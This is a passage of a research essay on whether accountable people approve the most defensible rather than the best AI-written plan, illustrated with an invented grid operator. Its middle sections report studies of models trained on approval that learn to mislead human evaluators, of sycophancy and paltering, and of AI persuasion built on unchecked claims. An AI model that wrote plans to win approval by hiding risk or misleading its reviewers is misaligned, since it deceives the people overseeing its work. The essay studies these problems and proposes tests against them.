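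Hüholt and Szech cite a 2021 experiment in which people punished a decision-maker less for a bad result if he had delegated the task to a machine rather than to a person. They cite another in which observers rewarded people less for delegating to a machine. The people in the studies of judges and lending teams kept some part in the decision, so those studies do not establish how observers would treat someone who had delegated it completely.

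### Bail hearings and malpractice cases

Real judges behave as if a recommendation protects them. Kentucky has used a score to assess defendants' risk before trial since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed. Judges could already see these scores when, in June 2011, they also began to receive recommendations for defendants who scored below a cut-off, according to *Algorithmic Help* in the newsletter Plausibly Exogenous (2023). In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) used this change to separate the effect of the recommendation from the effect of the score. In marginal cases, a recommendation of leniency made lenient bail 30% to 40% more common. Earlier versions of the research put the increase at 40% or 50%.

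Albright argues that a visible mistake, such as releasing someone who then committed a violent crime, was less damaging to judges because they could point to the recommendation afterwards. This fits the evidence, but she observed only the judges' decisions, not the public's reaction, so the judges may have expected protection that voters would not have given them. They may also have read the recommendation as official guidance on how much risk was acceptable, which a score alone does not provide. Judges also departed from lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk score.

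If judges mainly wanted protection from blame, public scrutiny should affect their decisions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that release decisions returned to normal soon after competitive partisan elections, and that how often defendants broke the rules before trial changed little. They conclude that this kind of scrutiny does not lead judges to use algorithms more effectively.

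In 2021, Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer tested the legal side more directly by asking 2,000 American adults, acting as mock jurors, to judge a doctor whose treatment had harmed a patient. When an AI system had recommended standard care, participants were less inclined to hold the doctor liable for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it had recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice and giving standard care did not similarly protect the doctor. Following normal practice and agreeing with the AI system both seem to have counted in the doctor's favor.

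In a 2025 study by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, mock jurors judged a radiologist sued for missing a brain bleed. About 56% sided with the patient when the radiologist had not used AI. That share rose to about 73% when an AI system had detected the bleed. It was about 50% when the AI system had also missed it, which was not clearly lower than without AI. Results were similar in a version about lung cancer. Jurors judged radiologists who had disagreed with the AI system less harshly when told how often it raised false alarms.

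So overriding AI brought the radiologist more blame but made little difference for the judge. One likely reason is that the bleed was either on the scan or not, and the AI system had found it. Probation requires deciding how much danger to accept, which people may think a judge should do personally. The operator's decision involves both facts and a judgment about risk. Reviewers could treat her like the radiologist if she dismisses a warning that Plan A will overload a line, but she is more like the judge if she accepts the system's estimates and gives safety more weight than its ranking does.

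### When a recommendation gives cover

People also judge themselves more gently than others judge them. In one study by Nyilasy and colleagues, participants imagined either being the employee on the lending team or judging that employee from outside. With an AI teammate, they rated their own responsibility at 56 out of 100 and another employee's at 64. The gap was about the same with a human teammate (45 for themselves and 55 for another employee), so AI does not seem to cause it. But an operator who relies on her own sense of who would be to blame will probably underestimate how much her reviewers will blame her.

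How much blame a person avoids also depends on whether people can blame the adviser. In the Zurich game, leaving the choice to another person spared the first player 70% of the punishment, but leaving it to a die spared only about 36%. An AI system probably falls between the two, because it gives reasons and has a developer whom people can blame, but nobody can punish the system itself. The experiments on judges suggest that someone who follows its advice but keeps the final decision could get even less protection than the die gave.

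In the invented example of the three plans, the size of this protection determines which plan the operator approves. With a penalty of 100 for any failure, she chose Plan B, which was worth 4.54 to her, although Plan A was better for the organisation. If the AI system ranked A first and following it spared her 70% of the penalty, A would be worth 6.0 to her (7.5 − 0.05 × 30), and she would approve the better plan. If following it spared her only 35%, A would be worth 4.25 and she would stay with B.

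A ranking can also do harm. With a penalty of 40, she would have chosen A on her own, because A is worth 5.50 and B 5.14. If the system ranks B first and overriding it raises the penalty for a failure of A to 60, A is worth only 4.50 and she will switch to B. The effect on her choice depends heavily on whether the system's ranking reflects the aims she set beforehand. A tool that only lists the evidence for and against each plan, as GridOptions does, gives her less protection from blame if she approves A, but she also faces no added penalty for overriding a ranking.

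## Will accountable approvers pick the most defensible AI plan?

To test this directly, researchers could give people several AI-written plans whose value the researchers already know, hold some of those people accountable, and record which plans they approve. No published experiment appears to have done this, so any answer has to be inferred from experiments that each cover part of the problem.

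### The nearest experiments

The closest evidence comes from a field experiment in *Barriers to AI Adoption*. Almog (2025) hired 450 American freelancers to sort images. They gave an answer, saw an AI recommendation and could then change their answer. An HR specialist would review their results, and 30% of them would be offered a second job at double the pay. The specialist saw how accurate each worker's final answers were and, for some workers, also how often they had switched to the AI's answer. All the workers knew that the specialist's task was to predict their accuracy at the same job, with the same AI help.

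Workers switched to the AI system's answer in 30.5% of cases when the specialist could not see it, and in 26.2% when the specialist could. Final accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. The workers whose switching was visible spent longer on their first answers, but neither those answers nor their judgment about when to switch was any better. Their worry about being seen to rely on AI was realistic. When Almog paid returning workers to rate one another purely on expected accuracy, they marked a colleague down slightly more for taking three extra AI recommendations than for one wrong answer. In a companion experiment, *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), people used recommendations less even when being seen to rely on them could not affect their pay.

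Both groups of freelancers were accountable for their results and differed only in what the reviewer could see of their choices, much as in Prat's model of the fund manager. But each image had a right answer, so nobody faced a hard tradeoff. The defensible course for the freelancers was also to trust their own judgment, whereas Kentucky judges seem to have found it safer to follow a recommendation. An operator's most defensible plan could therefore be the AI system's top recommendation in one control room and a visible departure from it in another.

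Other experiments partly address this question. In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025), 30 people earned bonuses for accepting correct AI-written plans and rejecting incorrect ones, but they had no audience and faced no tradeoff. In a laboratory experiment without AI, people who had to justify their choice between two projects were less likely to choose the one with the higher risk and return. An operator who switched from Plan A to Plan B would also be moving toward lower risk and return.

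### What each view predicts for the operator

Suppose Plan A best serves the aims the operator recorded and Plan B is easiest to defend. The four views predict different responses to three changes in the approver's situation.

| Change | Choosing by reasons | Avoiding blame and regret | Rational self-protection | Thinking harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers will question her choice | More B, if B has the clearest argument | More C | More B, or C if a failure costs her enough | More A |
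| The AI systems add B2, a worse copy of B | More B | No change | No change, unless B2 tells her something new | Little change |
| A goes ahead unless she objects | Little change | More A | More A, if silence protects her from blame | No change |

The prospect of review should make the approver more likely to choose Plan A only if having to justify a choice improves it. Even then, the effect would depend on the conditions that Lerner and Tetlock listed. If she becomes more likely to choose B instead, adding B2 would help to show whether she is convinced or protecting herself, because it gives her an argument for B without changing the consequences she would face for a failure.

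More than one explanation could be right for operators in the same control room. One operator may dread causing a blackout while another has calculated how it would affect her career, and averaging their choices would hide the difference.

### Plans written to win approval

In most of the experiments on hard tradeoffs, researchers wrote the options and had no reason to make one of them appealing. AI systems, however, are often trained on people's approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and developers train the first model to produce outputs that the second scores highly. If people approve whatever is easy to justify, this training rewards outputs that are easy to justify.

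Suppose two drafts of Plan A have the same content. One opens with the 5% chance of failure, and half of its readers approve it. The other puts that figure in an appendix, and 60% approve it. Training will favor the second draft, even though nobody meant to hide the risk and the grid would run no better.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to measure this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs, then had people judge the results within 3 or 10 minutes. Training raised the share of outputs people accepted by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed the share that were correct. In one version of the story task, people accepted 41% of wrong answers before training and 65% after.

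Much of that result may be an artefact. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, a critique published in ICLR Blogposts, reports that the training code cut the stories so short that roughly 87% of the questions became unanswerable. The model that scored the answers never saw the stories. When the critics supplied the full text and used a newer model in one of the three set-ups, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the part with human judges. They accept that training on approval can reward misleading people, but doubt that this experiment shows how often it does.

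The critics are probably right about questions that a grader can check. But planners could face a situation similar to the flawed set-up. If the people who grade plans during training can't tell how a plan would turn out, a model can raise its score mainly by making plans sound better.

Newer evidence supports the same conclusion. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users, and later said that a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), training on feedback increased the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating by 48%, to more than 80%. In a marketplace test, it also produced more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with true statements). Paltering would be especially hard to catch in a plan, because a reviewer who checked every sentence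 would find no error.

The approvals that models learn from can also be unreliable. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that excluding the least consistent raters reversed the majority's judgment of harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, secretly swapped people's stated preferences between pieces of text, and 91% of the swaps went unnoticed. Wu also deliberately corrupted training labels and found that between a sixth and a third of them had to be wrong before the reward signal halved, yet the standard measure of accuracy barely changed. A developer could therefore train a planner on confused approvals without noticing a problem in the usual tests.

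One possible remedy is to have evaluators rate advice after seeing a simulation of its consequences, as *RLHS* (2025) proposes. This would suit grid plans better than most advice, since engineers already simulate power networks.

### How persuasive the case for a plan could be

An AI system can also argue for a plan because someone has instructed it to. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested how persuasively current models can do this. In text conversations about British policy, AI systems moved people's opinions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than elite debaters did. The debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight hours preparing. After further coaching, including practice against the AI system that had beaten them, they were still 4.1 points behind.

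The lead disappeared when the researchers limited an AI system to messages as short and slow as the debaters'. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without the limit and about 12 with it, and the number of claims closely predicted how much people changed their views. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. People also could not tell them apart, since the share of false claims barely correlated (0.05) with whether they thought their partner had made things up.

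AI conversations also raised donations to Save the Children by 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, compared with just under 7 pence for professional canvassers. The change in opinion shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. Such fading would help little in a control room, where the approval takes effect the same day.

These participants were members of the public discussing political questions, while an operator knows the grid and can check some of the figures. The AI systems' lead over human persuaders was smaller, but still present, among people who already knew more about the issue. The experiments with restricted messages suggest limiting how much a system may write in favor of its plan, though nobody has shown that a page limit on documents works as the message limit did in conversation.

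### When the proposers share a fault

Asking several AI systems for plans protects the operator only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each of three systems has a 20% chance of understating Plan A's risk. All three will understate it less than 1% of the time (0.2³ = 0.008) if their mistakes are independent, but 20% of the time if the mistakes all come from one shared fault. In that case, their agreement gives the operator no more evidence about the risk than one system's assessment would.

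Real systems seem to fall somewhere in between. In 2025, Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the errors of several hundred language models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models tended to make more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. These were factual errors, and it is less clear how much models share a habit of writing plans that people like to approve. They might, because developers use similar methods and similar people as raters. An operator who wants real alternatives could give the proposers different aims, for example by asking one for the largest benefit that keeps risk below 5%.

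### Evaluators that see the plans first

When AI systems write dozens of plans, other systems will probably reduce them to a shortlist, as in Drexler's open agency model. If those systems favor safe-looking plans, Plan A may never reach the operator. She would then correctly choose B over C, and a review of her reasoning would find nothing wrong.

There is some evidence for such a leaning. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found that models giving moral advice had a stronger omission bias than people. Their preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, compares GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3 with 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that the models still showed the bias in more everyday dilemmas, but the human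 participants did not. The models' advice also depended on which option counted as "yes". Cheung and colleagues think both biases probably come from the training that turns a language model into a chatbot.

In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) tested more models on 218 dilemmas, each in two forms. In one dilemma, a friend could put an injured deer out of its misery. In the first form, the model must say whether it would have him do it. In the second, he is about to do it, and the model must say whether it would stop him. A model that answers no to both avoids acting each time but is inconsistent about whether the deer should be killed.

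| Model | No to both (omission bias) | Yes to both (action bias) | Same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 12B | 55% | 1% | 44% |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 30% | 5% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 49% | 5% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 11% | 5% | 84% |
| Qwen3.5, 9B | 27% | 8% | 64% |
| Qwen3.5, 27B | 17% | 1% | 82% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45% | 2% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6% | 23% | 71% |

The numbers with a B give each model's size in billions of parameters, and within each family the larger model had less omission bias. A model that answered at random would answer no to both a quarter of the time and yes to both another quarter, so the gap between those two columns is more informative than either column alone. Judged by that gap, seven of the eight models lean towards inaction and Gemini leans towards action.

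For their test, Lee and colleagues kept only dilemmas on which models role-playing different schools of moral philosophy had disagreed. The average omission bias was about 30% on those dilemmas and 12% on the ones they left out, so the test suits hard tradeoffs but would exaggerate the problem for routine plans. Avoiding action also always meant answering "no", so the test cannot separate a reluctance to act from the sensitivity to "yes" and "no" that Cheung and colleagues found. The table includes none of the most capable models of 2026, which may do better if the pattern with model size holds for them.

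Asking models to consider moral principles before answering reduced their omission bias, but action bias sometimes increased. A supervisor can check an evaluator more directly with the same pairing by asking whether to start Plan A, then telling it that A will start at six o'clock and asking whether to stop it. An evaluator that answers no both times should not draw up the shortlist.

The reasons an AI evaluator gives may matter as much as its verdicts. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) had 228 people screen 48 proposals with no AI help, with AI verdicts alone, or with AI verdicts and written reasons. The written reasons may have led people to reject more of the unconventional proposals with high potential. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) ran an experiment with 290 people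 and found that those who saw a recommendation required less evidence before deciding. An evaluator that recommends B and explains why could therefore give the operator a defensible plan along with a justification for choosing it.

### Arguments from both sides

Hackenburg and colleagues' participants heard only one side. Giving each plan its own AI advocate might help, just as arguing in groups helps people who disagree. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues had people answer questions about stories they could not read. People were right 88% of the time after following a debate between two language models, compared with 60% without help. In 2025, Salman Rahman and colleagues found that people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after two AI advisers argued opposing sides than after consulting one adviser.

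*Confirmation bias* (2025) found no overall advantage for the simple forms of AI assistance it tested, although arguments for both answers did help people when the AI system's own answer was wrong. That is useful to an approver, who most needs help when the ranking is wrong. But if the arguments also make her doubt good advice, she may be no better off on average.

All of these questions had right answers. AI advocates, like human colleagues, could settle whether the forecast for Plan B ignores a weak line, but not how much benefit to give up for safety. Unless the operator has already decided on that tradeoff, a debate may only give her better arguments for defending B.

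### How often people approve what agents propose

The best data come from programming. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approved 93% of the agent's requests for permission to act. It also found that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions and experienced users in more than 40%, although experienced users interrupted it more often. Miku Watanabe and colleagues found that maintainers of public projects accepted 84% of 567 code changes made with Claude Code, compared with 91% of similar changes made without it.

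A high approval rate does not prove that approvers are careless. If 93% of requests are harmless, someone who reads each one closely will approve 93%, and so may someone who approves almost without looking. To tell them apart, researchers need to include requests they know to be bad. Most of these permissions also cover single steps that a programmer can undo, and approvers accept or refuse each request rather than choose among rival plans.

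A rising approval rate is just as ambiguous, because the plans may have improved or may only have become more persuasive. Gaube and colleagues distinguish people who oversee single outputs from people who watch a system over many tasks. Only the second group could notice that approvals were rising while results on the grid stayed the same.

### A test with known outcomes

A test of the main question is within reach of a university laboratory or a large grid company:

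1. Researchers have several AI systems write plans for a simulated grid. They run each plan thousands of times to find its value under fixed aims, which include a rate of exchange between benefit and risk.
2. Separate raters, who do not see those values, score how easily an approver could justify each plan to an inquiry. The researchers keep sets in which the most defensible plan is worth less than the best one, and add some in which the same plan is both.
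3. Participants study the aims and the rate. The researchers then assign them at random to choose in private or to expect questions from a panel that can raise or cut their pay.
4. Each participant approves one plan or none. Nobody may edit a plan, as users could in *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), because an edited plan would no longer have a known value.

The main result is the share of each group that approves the defensible but worse plan. The sets in which one plan is both best and most defensible help to explain this result. Accountable people are probably thinking harder if they choose the best plan more often in every set, but if they do so only when it is also the most defensible, they are probably choosing whichever plan is easiest to defend.

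Suppose that 50% of the private group would approve the defensible but worse plan, and accountability raises this to 60%. For an 80% chance of detecting the rise with a two-sided test at the 5% level, each group needs

n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.55 × 0.45) + 0.842 × √(0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4)]² ÷ 0.10² ≈ 388

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level, the 0.842 comes from the 80% chance of detecting the rise, and 0.55 is the average of the two shares. The experiment would need 776 people in all, or 388 per group. Detecting a rise of 5 points instead of 10 would take about 1,565 people per group.

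Few companies could find 776 grid operators, but a study would need fewer if each operator judged several sets of plans. Ten choices by one person provide less information than ten choices by different people, because some operators are cautious every time. If each operator judged ten sets and the correlation between one person's choices were 0.3, about 144 operators per group would be enough (388 × 3.7 ÷ 10).

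The same design could test the other predictions by adding B2 to some sets, or by letting Plan A go ahead unless the participant objects. Testing whether accountability strengthens the effect of adding B2 would require many more participants, since detecting a 10-point difference between two effects takes about four times as many people as detecting a 10-point effect. Researchers could also compare two versions of the same plan, one written by a system trained on approval and the other by a system trained on simulated results. Because both versions would have the same value, any difference in approval would come from the writing.

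The panel has to matter more to the participants than the class did to Simonson's students, so researchers should measure beforehand how much participants fear a failure. They should also preregister the test and report the range of effects the data allow. With 388 people per group, a measured difference of zero would still be compatible with a true change of up to about seven percentage points in either direction.
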